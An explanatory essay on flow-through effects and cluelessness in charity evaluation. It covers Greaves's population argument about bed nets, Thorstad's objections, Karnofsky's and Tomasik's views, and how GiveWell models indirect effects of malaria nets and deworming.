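# Flow-through effects and cluelessness in effective altruism and charity evaluation

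## What are flow-through effects, and why might they leave a donor clueless?

A gift to a charity usually has one intended result. Money for bed nets is meant to prevent deaths from malaria, and money for school uniforms is meant to keep children in school. The gift also has other consequences, some of which may last for generations. People who try to give effectively disagree about how much weight a donor should put on these other consequences. Most of that disagreement has taken place within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and time.

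Many donors rely on GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Its staff review the evidence for different programmes, above all randomised controlled trials (experiments that assign a programme to some people by chance and compare them with the rest), and publish recommendations. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which funds insecticide-treated bed nets, has long been one of the charities it recommends and is the standard example in this debate. Such recommendations are based on a cost-effectiveness analysis, a model that estimates how much good a programme does per dollar. The simplest kind counts a single outcome, such as deaths averted per dollar for nets or extra years of schooling per dollar for school uniforms. Comparing nets with uniforms then requires a judgement about how many years of schooling are worth as much as one life.

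A programme's direct effect is the outcome its funders are aiming for. Flow-through effects are the programme's indirect consequences. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2020), then director of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, uses the term narrowly, for consequences of the direct effect itself. If children spend more years in school, for example, their country may later become more prosperous, and its politics may change. Greaves separates these from side effects, which a programme causes in other ways. When foreign donors pay for clinics, local people may put less pressure on their own government to provide health care, whether or not the clinics cure anyone. Other writers use the term more loosely. GiveWell's 2013 blog post *Flow-through effects* is about the broad tendency of economic development and "general human empowerment" to improve life in unexpected ways.

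The narrow distinction has some practical use. A charity can sometimes avoid a side effect by working differently, for example by sending its money through the health ministry, but the downstream consequences of a child's survival would follow no matter who saved the child.

### Greaves's argument

By her own account, Greaves used to give £10 or £20 a month, with serious doubts about whether aid worked. Then a student told her that GiveWell had examined the evidence, and she felt confident enough to give about a tenth of her salary. In an October 2020 talk to an effective altruism student conference, she argued from three premises that this confidence may have been premature.

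Greaves's first claim is that the effects a cost-effectiveness analysis leaves out are almost certainly larger in total than the effects it measures. She means that the unmeasured effects probably outweigh the measured ones even in expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. This is a stronger claim than that any donation might, through some freak chain of events, lead to a war or a medical breakthrough. A donor who can't foresee such a chain has no reason to act on it.

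The second premise is that these effects are far harder to estimate. Nobody can run a trial long enough to measure what a programme does over a hundred years.

The third is that remote effects matter morally as much as near ones. Greaves supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose you knew that pressing a red button today would set off a nuclear explosion in two thousand years and kill millions of people. You would have an overwhelming reason not to press it, and the delay would not weaken that reason. Because the case assumes you know what the button does, it shows only that distant people count. It doesn't show how to act when you don't know the effects of your actions, which is the problem the donor faces.

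If all three premises hold, unmeasured effects mostly determine the total effect of a donation, and a donor who follows GiveWell's figures is relying on the small part that is measured. GiveWell has added more effects to its model over the years, but in Greaves's view this expands what the model covers only slightly. Even the 2020 analysis of AMF left out almost everything about population size in later generations.

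Greaves's main example is population. When a donor's bed nets save a child, the direct effect is that the child lives for another 60 years or so. The child will probably grow up to have children, which makes the next generation larger. But parents tend to have fewer children where fewer children die, which makes it smaller (David Roodman reviewed the evidence on this in 2014). Greaves thinks these two effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly, so the expected change in the next generation's size is not zero. If things go well for humanity, thousands more generations will follow.

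Suppose, for illustration, that saving one child's life changes the size of each later generation by an expected twentieth of a person, up or down, and that 2,000 generations follow. The total change is 100 people. If each lives 60 years, that is 6,000 life-years, 100 times the 60 the child gained.

The donor doesn't know whether to count those 6,000 life-years as a benefit, because she doesn't know whether the population will rise or fall, or whether a larger population is a good thing. The second question depends on how population affects economic growth, peace and conflict, and the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilisation. Answering only one of the two questions would not help her much. The long-run effect is good if saving lives raises the population and more people are better, or if it lowers the population and fewer people are better. Otherwise it is bad. Some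 philosophers hold that creating an extra happy person is neither good nor bad. They can leave the extra lives themselves out of the sum, but they still have to ask how a larger population affects everyone else.

It seems odd to claim that an effect dominates the expected value when its sign (whether it is good or bad on balance) is unknown. If a donor thought the good and bad possibilities equally likely and equally large, they would average out to zero, and the 60 life-years would decide the matter. The argument works only if the donor doesn't know even what probabilities to assign to the outcomes, and suspects that any reasonable assignment would give a large expected value, whether positive or negative. Four years earlier, Greaves had worked out when a donor is in that position.

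### Simple and complex cluelessness

The older worry about unforeseeable consequences applies to any act, not just to charity. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), illustrates it with someone who stops on the way home from work to help an old lady across the road. Both of them are now slightly later than they would have been, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Sooner or later the delays reach a couple who would have conceived a child that day. A different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child and its descendants do traces back to the decision to help. The consequences of those lives almost certainly matter more than one safe crossing. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of reasoning to attack the idea that we can judge acts by their consequences.

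Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show that an act's many accidental effects, some good and some bad, need not actually cancel out. Take *n* independent steps, each of size one and equally likely to go up or down. The average distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the square root of *n*, reaching about 80 after 10,000 steps. So we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will in fact turn out better than walking on.

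In expectation, though, the accidental effects do cancel. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If both stories have probability *p* and the dictator does harm *H*, then helping and walking past each carry an expected harm of *pH*. The difference is zero, which leaves only the foreseeable benefit of helping. Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for cases like this, where we don't know an act's remote effects but have no reason to expect good ones more than bad ones.

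The step relies on a principle of indifference, which says to give possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman and many philosophers of probability reject this principle because it gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone about to see a book drawn from an unfamiliar shelf could put the chance that it is red at a half by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or at a tenth by dividing them into ten colours. Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle fails and that no one has yet formulated the right restricted one. But she points out that nobody gives up on indifference altogether. We all apply it to a coin we know nothing about, and medical statisticians start from something like it when they interpret a trial. The pairs of stories about the old lady seem as clear a case for it as there could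 be.

The bed nets, by contrast, are a case of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. There are real reasons to expect one act's remote effects to be systematically better than another's, real reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other. A donor to AMF can find serious arguments that the world has too many people and serious arguments that it has too few. An argument about pressure on land and water does not mirror an argument about how a larger population produces more inventions, so symmetry can't justify giving the two conclusions equal probability. Nor does any sensible principle require us to assign a probability of 50 per cent whenever a debate is unresolved. Greaves thinks we cannot entirely dismiss the possibility that saving children does more harm than good through overpopulation, but cannot be confident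 of it either. She explores representing this state of mind with a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than she believes. If so, cluelessness would also be a problem for everyday acts such as helping an old lady cross the road, and the donor's case would still be difficult.

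Greaves suspects that the worry already leads people to give less. Many who find effective altruism attractive donate little or nothing. Few of them think that giving is harmful, so she attributes this to their wanting more assurance that the money does good. Others hedge by giving much less than they otherwise would.

### Do the effects last?

The argument depends most on its first premise, which is also the most open to challenge. The sum above holds only if a small change in population carries on undiminished for 2,000 generations, and perhaps it doesn't. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which soon shrink to nothing.

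Greaves answers Smart with the example of the old lady, in which the number of people whose identities an act has changed grows with each generation. This is a good answer about actual effects, but it does little to support the first premise, which concerns expected effects, because on her own account changes of identity cancel in expectation. To support that premise, she needs to show that systematic effects, such as the change in population size, last, and the example gives no evidence about those.

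The strongest case against flow-through effects lasting is in David Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism*. Thorstad criticizes longtermism, roughly the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, but his reasoning also applies to bed nets. He argues that for most acts, the probability of a long-run impact falls faster than the size of the impact rises, which he calls rapid diminution. Suppose an act's long-run impact follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of an impact of more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and vast impacts are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the expected value.

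As evidence that the world is like this, Thorstad cites persistence studies, in which economists look for historical events with lasting effects. Half a century after American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects do seem to have lasted, such as the damage the African slave trade did to social trust, but Thorstad notes that such findings are rare and often disputed, and that most of the events behind them also had enormous short-term effects. The bombing studies are especially awkward for Greaves because her example is about population. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a writer on the Effective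 Altruism Forum similarly judges that the benefits of measurable global health programmes last for years or decades and then decay to zero.

The best reply to the bombing evidence comes from a footnote in a comment by the user trammell on Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. A city that regains its old population may still be smaller than it would have been without the bombing. If it fell, say, ten years behind its growth path and stayed ten years behind, most of the bombing's effect on population could still lie in the future.

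This answers the point about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which compares each city with its own past. It is a weaker answer to the comparison between areas, because a permanent lag should show up as a gap between places that were heavily bombed and places that were not. Even that comparison leaves some doubt, because a study can miss a small gap, and a bombed district may refill with people from elsewhere. Its recovery is then little evidence about the country's total population, which is what a donor to AMF needs to know about.

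Economists can study that question with models. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) asked whether someone who cares equally about all generations should put preventing human extinction above everything else. They explain in a later summary that the usual case for doing so assumes the global population would partly recover from a lesser catastrophe. If it would not recover, the deaths would leave the population permanently smaller, and by the same logic, saving a child from malaria would make it permanently larger. So Greaves's first premise depends partly on an unsettled question in demography.

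Probability also supports her argument to some extent. If the made-up figure of 6,000 life-years has only a one-in-ten chance of applying because population changes may not persist, the expected effect is still 600 life-years, ten times the direct effect of 60. For the expected effect to fall below the direct one, a donor would have to put the chance of persistence under one in a hundred, and a few studies of bombed regions hardly justify that much confidence. Thorstad accepts that some acts have a real chance of changing the far future by much more than they change the present, and says that the argument can't rest on rapid diminution alone.

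He therefore adds a second consideration, which he calls washing out. He argues that we know so little about the distant future that we should start from the view that good and bad long-run effects are about equally likely, and let forecasts change that view only slightly. In one model he describes, the donor begins with an estimate of zero, receives a noisy forecast, and multiplies it by *D* = 1 / (1 + *N*/*P*), where *N* is the variance of the forecast's error and *P* is the variance of the donor's starting view. If *N* is 99 times *P*, *D* is 0.01, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved counts as 10. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, builds a similar model in which the noise increases with distance in time. If predictability falls quickly enough, near-term effects may decide what we ought to do.

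However, both models start from zero, and a donor in Greaves's position has been given no reason to start there. She has heard real arguments on each side and can't say which are stronger. Thorstad allows in a footnote that complete symmetry may be the wrong assumption in cases of complex cluelessness. His evidence that effects fade doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is the more serious challenge to the first premise, though for now it falls well short of refuting it.

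Flow-through effects would also take time to fade. Within thirty years of the donation, well before most of these effects had died away, the next generation could be larger or smaller, the district could be richer, and the health ministry could have stopped paying for clinics. A model that counts only deaths averted includes none of these changes.

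## Are the indirect effects of helping people good on the whole?

A donor could accept leaving most of a programme's effects unmeasured if she had good reason to think they were usually good. In GiveWell's May 2013 post on flow-through effects, co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that people who become healthier, richer or better educated tend to use their new abilities in ways that also help others. A bed net that keeps a child alive would then also benefit the people that child later helps. Karnofsky thought the indirect benefits could conceivably "swamp" the direct one.

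Karnofsky drew on broad historical evidence. Since the Industrial Revolution, life has improved in nearly every way that anyone has measured. Rich countries do better than poor ones on nearly every measure he could think of, from life expectancy and reported happiness to civil rights and girls' education. Many fears about technology had not come true. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, rose sharply in the mid-twentieth century and later fell far below their mid-century level. Karnofsky granted that people often had to work to avert such problems, but he thought that growing wealth made them more willing and able to do so. Environmentalism, civil rights movements and large-scale foreign aid all date from the last two centuries.

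Karnofsky concluded that indirect effects are one more source of error in cost-effectiveness estimates, and that helping people who are well placed to help others is especially valuable. He also concluded that work on one problem may help to solve others, so a donor who cares only about women's education might conceivably do best by paying for bed nets. He had described one way this could happen two weeks earlier, in GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013). If malaria declines, some of the people who fund work against it will move their money to other problems. He called this the "fungibility of good". The benefit depends on how well those funders choose their next cause, and Karnofsky believed that a great deal of giving involves very little thought.

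Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the giving organisation Giving What We Can, raised several objections in the comments. Wealth and good lives are correlated, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. Ord believed that each causes the other, but he based this on general life experience. Extra income is also worth less the more you have. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, going from $500 a year to $1,000 is worth as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, so even exponential growth adds to well-being only at a steady rate. Finally, Ord argued that even if development is good, the benefit from a donor's contribution to it could be tiny compared with the benefit of the lives she saves directly. The world economy then produced about $70 trillion a year, so it might take enormous sums to enrich it enough to improve well-being much.

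Karnofsky conceded that he was far from having shown how large the effects are. He also agreed that a dollar given to a good health charity does more good than a dollar added to incomes in a developing country, and claimed only that the comparison is "muddier than it appears". Ord's point about size seems to me to matter most for a donor, and nothing in the history answers it. We can learn something from two centuries of rising living standards about what happens when whole societies get richer, but very little about how much one more survivor of malaria adds.

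### Do indirect benefits change which charity is better?

The philosopher Nick Beckstead questioned whether flow-through effects should make donors care less about how important a problem is. If solving one problem does ten times as much direct good as solving another, he would expect it to have ten times the flow-through effects as well. Counting those effects would then not change how the two problems compare. The comparison could change if the problems differed in their "flow-through ratio", Beckstead's term for the amount of indirect good per unit of direct good.

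Karnofsky replied with an example. Suppose we have a 10 per cent chance of solving Problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1 per cent chance of solving Problem Y, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, working on X saves 100 lives in expectation and working on Y saves 1,000. Now suppose that each person saved has a 1 per cent chance of trying to solve whichever problem remains, with the same odds of success as ours. If we solve X, the 1,000 survivors will make about ten attempts at Y, which gives roughly a 1 per cent chance of saving a million people, or another 10,000 lives in expectation. Karnofsky concluded that X was better by a factor of about ten.

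The calculation leaves out the fact that those 10,000 lives depend on solving X, which has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. They therefore add 1,000 expected lives to the value of working on X, bringing it to 1,100, compared with about 1,000 for Y. X is ten times better only once it has been solved, but it is still striking that indirect effects eliminate Y's tenfold lead.

Beckstead had a different objection, that the example contains only two problems. Solving Y would save enough people to solve X a thousand times over, but X needs solving only once, so nearly all of their ability to help would go unused. If there were many other problems like Y, each survivor would save ten more people in expectation (1 per cent × 0.1 per cent × 1 million), whichever problem he or she had been saved from. Counting both the survivors and the people they save in turn, solving X would save 1,100 lives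 and solving Y would save 11,000, which restores Y's tenfold lead.

After a few days' thought, Beckstead conceded that the example might apply where success is all-or-nothing and would change the world. Karnofsky agreed that it applied only to such cases and said this hadn't occurred to him when he posted it. He settled on the narrower claim that people do more good, directly and indirectly, when they work on problems they are well placed to solve. Beckstead had never disputed that flow-through effects make charities look more alike. One reason he gave is that the people who contribute most to general progress are often the hardest to help.

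Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose main concern is reducing suffering, thinks that many charities differ in expected cost-effectiveness by at most ten to a hundred times, not by the thousands that effective altruists sometimes claim. In his illustration, charity A scores 1,000 per dollar on its best-known outcome and charity B scores 1. On three other kinds of effect, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, which makes A about 147 times as cost-effective as B, rather than 1,000 times.

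In Beckstead's terms, A's flow-through ratio here is 30/1,000, or 0.03, and B's is 6. The gap shrinks because Tomasik has given B a ratio 200 times as high. With equal ratios, it would have stayed at a factor of a thousand. He has a reason to expect some narrowing, since a charity far ahead on one measure is unlikely to be equally far ahead on all the others. People also move between causes. If 5 per cent of a charity's recruits to one cause later move to a better one, recruiting for the first is worth about 5 per cent as much as recruiting for the second, before counting the first's direct effects.

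None of this implies that a typical charity does a hundredth as much good as the best. Tomasik stressed in a comment eight years later that his claim is about the size of a charity's total effect, and that he expects many charities to do net harm. Donors still have reason to choose carefully. If charity X has an expected value of zero and charity Y has one of 1,000, further study will almost certainly move the estimate for X away from zero, but it is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it, so for now a donor should give to Y.

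### How far does the historical record go?

Later in May 2013, in GiveWell's *Possible global catastrophic risks*, Karnofsky called such risks the "most worrying counterpoint" to his argument, since growing power over nature might also lead to a disaster that halts or reverses progress. He still thought that, from where the world stood, faster development was safer than slower development. It could bring cleaner energy and closer economic ties between countries, for example. GiveWell's *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* sets out his reasons for expecting faster development to raise the odds of a very good future relative to a bad one.

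By 2021 Karnofsky had looked at the history more closely and was more careful about what he concluded from it. Most charts of human progress begin quite recently. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, he counted six figures that start before 1700 among the 73 in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that argues for progress. His best guess was that life got worse when people took up farming, that nobody knows much about the trend over the following millennia, and that life improved rapidly after the Industrial Revolution. Since the improvement happened mainly in a few hundred unusual years, he thought it a mistake to infer that science, technology and empowerment reliably make life better.

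Even within those years the record is mixed. Karnofsky's companion post on the industrial era lists large and consistent improvements in poverty, hunger, health and education, but reports that the limited data on mental health are mostly flat and that deaths from drug use have risen since 1990. For animals, he called the rise of factory farming a "massive negative development". He was still fairly optimistic about humans. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, he summed up the best case for general progress as "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well". He expected progress to keep improving most people's lives for at least a few decades, though he would be wary if it suddenly accelerated.

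A few decades is long enough to cover the life of a child whom a bed net saves, but Greaves's argument concerns thousands of generations. If the donor counts effects on animals, she can't be sure whether the overall effect is good or bad even over those decades, because people who live longer and earn more tend to eat more meat.

### Do the unknowns cancel out?

Unlike Karnofsky, some donors accept that they can't tell whether the unmeasured effects are good or bad overall, and assume that they cancel out. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) recalls taking this view in 2005, when he told a friend that safer seat belts are good on balance because they prevent injuries and their long-term effects could equally well be good or bad.

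He then imagines his 2013 self continuing the argument. Seat belts keep people alive, and each of those people will eat over a thousand chickens and many more fish, so perhaps seat belts are bad. But safer cars encourage driving, which leads to more parking lots, and paved land no longer supports vast numbers of small animals that live briefly and die painfully, so seat belts look good again. More driving also warms the climate, which may destabilise politics and make compromise harder in the far future, so they look bad. But people who see fewer early deaths may feel less threatened and plan further ahead. At each stage his younger self assumes that the effects not yet mentioned cancel out, but the next one he considers reverses his verdict.

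Some of these reversals depend on Tomasik's unusual values. If you don't think that most small wild animals have lives full of suffering, you can leave out the effect of parking lots. The effects on chickens and the climate remain, and neither is offset by a matching effect in the opposite direction. Seat belts are therefore a case of what Greaves would later call complex cluelessness, and if you assume that the effects you haven't counted cancel out, your answer depends on where you stop counting.

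Tomasik also asks whether we can say anything about considerations that nobody has thought of yet. He suggests treating them as further draws from the same distribution as the ones we already know. His example is a boy called Andrew, who changes his mind several times about giving blood:

| What Andrew thinks or learns | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Needles look unpleasant (his first impression) | −1 | −1 |
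| Donated blood saves lives | 3 | 2 |
| People in rich countries damage nature, which matters more | −5 | −3 |
| Driving and farming hurt individual wild animals | −2 | −5 |
| Wild animals suffer anyway, and humans reduce their numbers | 10 | 5 |
| Giving blood takes time | −1 | 4 |

The five discoveries after the first impression have a mean of 1, which suggests that future ones will favour giving blood. But the standard error, which measures how far that mean could be off by chance, is 2.6, so the mean is almost no evidence of this. Even if we take the sample at face value, the total of the next five discoveries would have a standard deviation of about 13, easily enough to overturn Andrew's current 4. The method works better when the considerations mostly point one way. Nearly every consideration one can think of counts against starting fights with strangers in the street, so it is reasonable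 to expect that the next one will too.

Counting considerations is also rather arbitrary. Tomasik notes that the wild-animal entry could be split into 2 for vertebrates and 8 for invertebrates, which cuts the standard error from 2.6 to about 1.9 even though Andrew has learned nothing new. The writer Magnus Vinding raised a deeper problem with Tomasik, which is that new considerations can change our values and our whole picture of the world, and that they depend on one another in complicated ways. In the table, for example, the 10 makes sense only for someone who already accepts that individual animals matter, and anyone who accepts that would probably want to revise the −5. I think Vinding's objection rules out using the model to settle close cases like Andrew's, which are the ones for which a donor would want it.

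### Are wisdom and cooperation safer goals?

Tomasik advises supporting things that seem good across many possible futures, such as cooperation, democracy, institutions that help people reach compromises, and philosophical reflection. He argues that an altruist in 1800 who tried to pick the specific issue that would matter most centuries later would almost certainly have been wrong, but could have guessed that peace, reflection and good institutions would be important.

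Tomasik's list does not include economic growth or technology. He accepts that growth tends to make societies more tolerant and democratic, but it also brings dangerous technologies sooner, and he considers it unresolved whether the good effects outpace the risks. This is his main disagreement with Karnofsky's 2013 view. The record of the past two centuries can't settle it if the worst risks are new.

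Others have tried to work out what donors should measure instead. In *What proxies to use for flow-through effects?* (2013), Carl Shulman collected possible indicators of whether the long-run future is improving, and several of them track changes that have both good and bad effects. A larger world economy can more easily afford projects with a fixed cost, including both useful ones such as asteroid defence and harmful ones. Longer lives seem plainly good for the people who live them, and older populations are less violent, but older people also tend to hold the views of earlier periods, which is a drawback if morals improve with each generation. Technology makes us more capable but also brings dangerous transitions closer, and Shulman calls its net effect ambiguous.

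Indicators can also conflict. Shulman's list includes total population, as a possible good because more people means more potential inventors, and income per person. An extra survivor in a poor country raises total population but may at first lower income per person. Shulman also warns that a programme that raises one indicator may break its usual link with the others, which is Ord's point about correlation. Rich countries have better-educated citizens and fewer wars, but paying for schools won't necessarily reduce war.

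Tomasik considers three items on Shulman's list fairly robustly good, namely international peace and cooperation, the quality of institutions, and education that increases "wisdom". He is less sure about education in general. Wisdom avoids the reversals partly by definition, since we would hardly call something wisdom if it led people to choose badly. But a donor can't buy wisdom directly. She can fund school places or a debating programme, without knowing whether they will produce wisdom or just more capable people. The verdict on seat belts kept changing because of the same sort of question.

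Cooperation has a similar problem, because people can cooperate in doing harm. It is also just one of many considerations in another of Tomasik's examples, about whether a pope should relax the Catholic ban on birth control. Tomasik suggests that birth control might lead to a more cooperative future, but he has already listed four other considerations, some for relaxing the ban and some against, and he adds that the list goes on.

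Tomasik himself raises the hardest case, that of negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. If a wiser humanity would still choose to spread life through space, and suffering with it, then promoting wisdom could be bad by their standards. He replies that wiser people would probably have more sympathy for this minority and would at least see the advantage of bargaining with it. That seems plausible, but like the others, it is a guess about the far future. Peace and good institutions still look like better bets than seat belts, though only by degree, because more of the known considerations point the same way.

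### Human capacity and the dispute over population

A more modest version of Karnofsky's argument came up when users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether money should go to global health or to animal welfare. Saving lives and improving children's health builds human capacity, the argument runs. A healthy person in a reasonably functional society usually benefits other people, and some of those benefits, such as economic growth, compound over time. A hen that escapes a cage will not pass the favour on. (Work on animal welfare might still have large ripple effects by changing human values, as the defender of this view accepted.)

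One reply was that a donor who wants growth should fund it directly, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if a programme chosen to prevent malaria were also the best way to enrich later generations. The defender answered that broad improvements in health are more reliable than targeted long shots, and that few other programmes help to sustain the population. But the defender knew of no research on which health charities have the best indirect effects, and said the case rested on a broad and vague intuition that people are the ultimate resource.

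The sharpest disagreement was over whether bed nets add people at all. Wilde and colleagues (2020) found that distributing nets in sub-Saharan Africa reduced child deaths and raised fertility for one to three years, after which the effect on fertility turned negative. A critic inferred that nets might eventually shrink the population, and calculated how small a fall in fertility would be enough. At $5 a net and $5,500 per life saved, saving one life takes 1,100 nets. If two people sleep under each net and half of them are female, those nets cover 1,100 women and girls. One fewer birth among them would offset the life saved, a drop of 0.02 per cent from an average of 4.5 births each.

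The defender thought it extremely implausible that nets would prevent more than one birth for every child they save. Both sides were describing the same threshold, which sounds trivial as a percentage but large as a number of births per child saved. The critic's calculation shows that the study could easily miss a drop big enough to matter, but gives no reason to expect one. The most likely reason for parents to have fewer children is that they no longer need to replace one who died, and this can hardly prevent more births than the nets prevent deaths. Wilde and colleagues themselves suggest that women may have had the same number of children, but earlier.

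Roodman's 2014 review suggests that saving lives increases the population in some places and barely changes it in others. Where couples have about two children or fewer, he estimates that each death averted leads to nearly one fewer birth, so the population hardly changes. In countries such as Niger and Mali, where few couples seem to limit their families, he estimates that it leads to only a third to a half fewer births, so each life saved adds between half and two-thirds of a person. Donors who hope to build human capacity by adding people will therefore probably do so mainly where fertility is very high. Elsewhere, any gain would have to come from survivors being healthier and better educated than the children their parents would otherwise have had.

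## How do charity evaluators treat effects they cannot measure?

In August 2013, three months after his post on flow-through effects, Karnofsky joined a recorded phone call with four people who wanted GiveWell to study such effects: Beckstead, Shulman, Robert Wiblin of Giving What We Can, and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley. Christiano had argued in an essay that people know very little about the long-run effects of reducing poverty or speeding up technology, and that they should put far more effort into finding out. In the transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), one caller uses AMF as an example. GiveWell had worked hard to estimate how many infant deaths AMF's nets prevent per dollar, and the caller thought it should now ask how preventing those deaths changes a country 50, 100 or 1,000 years later.

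Karnofsky agreed that questions about long-run effects were very important, but doubted that anyone could answer them well enough to change a decision. A few calls to experts could establish whether a field already had plenty of funders, but he wouldn't trust a rough calculation about the next thousand years enough to drop a promising cause. He cared less about the size of an estimate than about how confident he could be in its lower end. The one big exception he could think of was GiveWell's shift from charity in rich countries to poor ones, and he had needed poverty statistics, travel and many conversations to be sure of that. Long-run questions would therefore "come last", after GiveWell had chosen its causes.

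One caller replied that hardly anyone had tried, and that half a dozen people could spend a couple of years on the problem and publish what they learned, even if they failed. The caller expected few concrete recommendations but thought the possible gain was large. Karnofsky said he would be glad to see someone do it, but pointed out that nobody else was doing GiveWell's surveys of causes either. Another reply was that GiveWell could do both in parallel, since knowing which kinds of scientific progress matter most would help a funder decide where to look for openings. Karnofsky had already read some of the research on the returns to science and was pessimistic about learning much more from it.

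A third point was that some experts believed parents respond to falling child mortality by having so many fewer children that saving lives shrinks the population, and a donor who knew this couldn't tell whether to trust GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell could spend another twenty years improving its analysis and quite possibly not change the ranking of its top charities. He may have been right, but donors care about more than the ranking. If saving lives did harm in the long run, every life-saving charity would look worse, and a donor would want to know that even if AMF still ranked first.

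The callers also discussed factory farming. A common view in Oxford was that donors can set animal welfare aside because helping animals has much smaller flow-through effects than helping people. Karnofsky also expected health programmes to have larger flow-through effects, but he wasn't ready to rule out factory farming. He argued that much of human progress came from people who did something new extremely well and got results nobody had predicted, so a cause with an unusually good opportunity might have large benefits that nobody can see yet.

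This argument covers only the unknown benefits. People who do something new extremely well can also cause harm that nobody predicted, and Karnofsky gave no reason to expect less harm than benefit, beyond his general view that progress has gone well. But he used the argument only to keep a cause under consideration, and the possibility of large unknown benefits may be enough for that.

### Roodman's review

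GiveWell did commission David Roodman to review the evidence on one of these questions, whether saving lives raises the population, and published his draft in 2014. He found that the answer depends on how much couples already limit the size of their families. He also concluded that births rarely fall by more than deaths, so the fear that saving lives shrinks the population is probably mistaken in most places.

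*David Roodman's draft writeup on the mortality-fertility connection*, from GiveWell, explains why this connection was hard to establish. Population growth tends to be slower where fewer children die. But child deaths usually fall as a country develops, and development also changes many other things that affect how many children people have. Comparing countries therefore can't show what would happen if a charity handed out nets and nothing else changed. GiveWell's staff had tried to review the research themselves but found that most of the key papers used methods that would take significant work to interpret.

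GiveWell had given the question only moderate priority because it made little difference to which charities to recommend or how to rank them. That position was easier to defend in 2014 than it would be now, because all of GiveWell's top charities then aimed mainly to raise living standards and AMF was temporarily off the list.

Roodman's answer also left open whether a larger population is good. In the comments, the reader Colin Rust raised the usual worry about land and water. Karnofsky thought that inventions, and emigrants who send money home, could make up for this. They debated for over a month without agreeing. The research produced a usable answer to the factual question, which was more than Karnofsky had predicted, but as he expected, it changed no recommendation.

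### Effects that GiveWell models

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which funds insecticide-treated nets, is again a GiveWell top charity. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) models a few of the nets' indirect effects explicitly, adjusts for about a dozen other factors with rough percentages, and leaves the rest out.

The main indirect effect in the model is on income, because children who avoid malaria may develop better and earn more as adults. The evidence comes from two studies of campaigns that wiped out malaria in the last century, one in the American South and Latin America and the other in India. Taken at face value, they imply that each case of malaria a child avoids raises adult income by 2.15 per cent. GiveWell cuts this by 70 per cent, partly because neither study was a randomised trial and partly because the gains appeared only among men.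 It then cuts the remainder by 10 per cent because nets reduce infection less than eradication did, which leaves about 0.6 per cent.

GiveWell measures benefits in units, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Preventing the death of a child under five is worth 116 units, and a 0.6 per cent rise in income is worth a little under a hundredth of a unit each year. GiveWell doubles the income value because people share income with their families, and counts it over a 40-year career that starts ten years after the child receives the net. With future gains discounted at 4 per cent a year, the income gain from each case avoided is worth 0.23 units. A $1 million grant in Uganda prevents about 80,000 childhood cases, which gives roughly 18,600 units from income, compared with about 39,300 from deaths averted. The effect on income is therefore 32 per cent of the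 modelled benefit.

If GiveWell extended the model to later generations, the results would depend heavily on the discount rate. At 4 per cent a year, a gain in income a century from now counts for about a fiftieth of the same gain today.

GiveWell also models a side effect of paying for nets, which is that other funders may spend their money elsewhere. In Uganda this lowers the estimate by 32 per cent. The reduction would be larger if the model didn't also count the good those funders do with the money they save.

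### Deworming

Deworming is the clearest case of a recommendation that depends on a long-run effect. Treating a child for parasitic worms costs about a dollar, and most of the children in these programmes have light infections or none. The case for treating them is that they may earn more as adults, and the evidence for this comes mainly from a single trial in Busia, Kenya, where researchers followed up the children 10, 15 and 20 years later. GiveWell directed about $40 million to deworming programmes in the year to June 2022.

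Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues at SoGive, another charity evaluator, spent about 200 hours checking the case for deworming. Averaged over the three follow-ups, income or consumption was about 10.9 per cent higher among children who had been in the programme longer. But chance alone would produce an earnings gap at least as large as the one observed about 30 per cent of the time. For consumption, the probability was about 6 per cent, so that evidence was stronger. Nobody knows how deworming would raise income or consumption, since reviews of around 50 trials found minimal short-run benefits for health, nutrition or schooling.

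GiveWell counts only 13 per cent of the measured effect, which turns a gain of 10.9 per cent into one of about 1.4 per cent. In 2023 it took off another 10 per cent in case the benefit fades over a career. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published that December, GiveWell concedes that nobody observes the true effect, so it can't check whether the discount brings its estimate closer to the truth.

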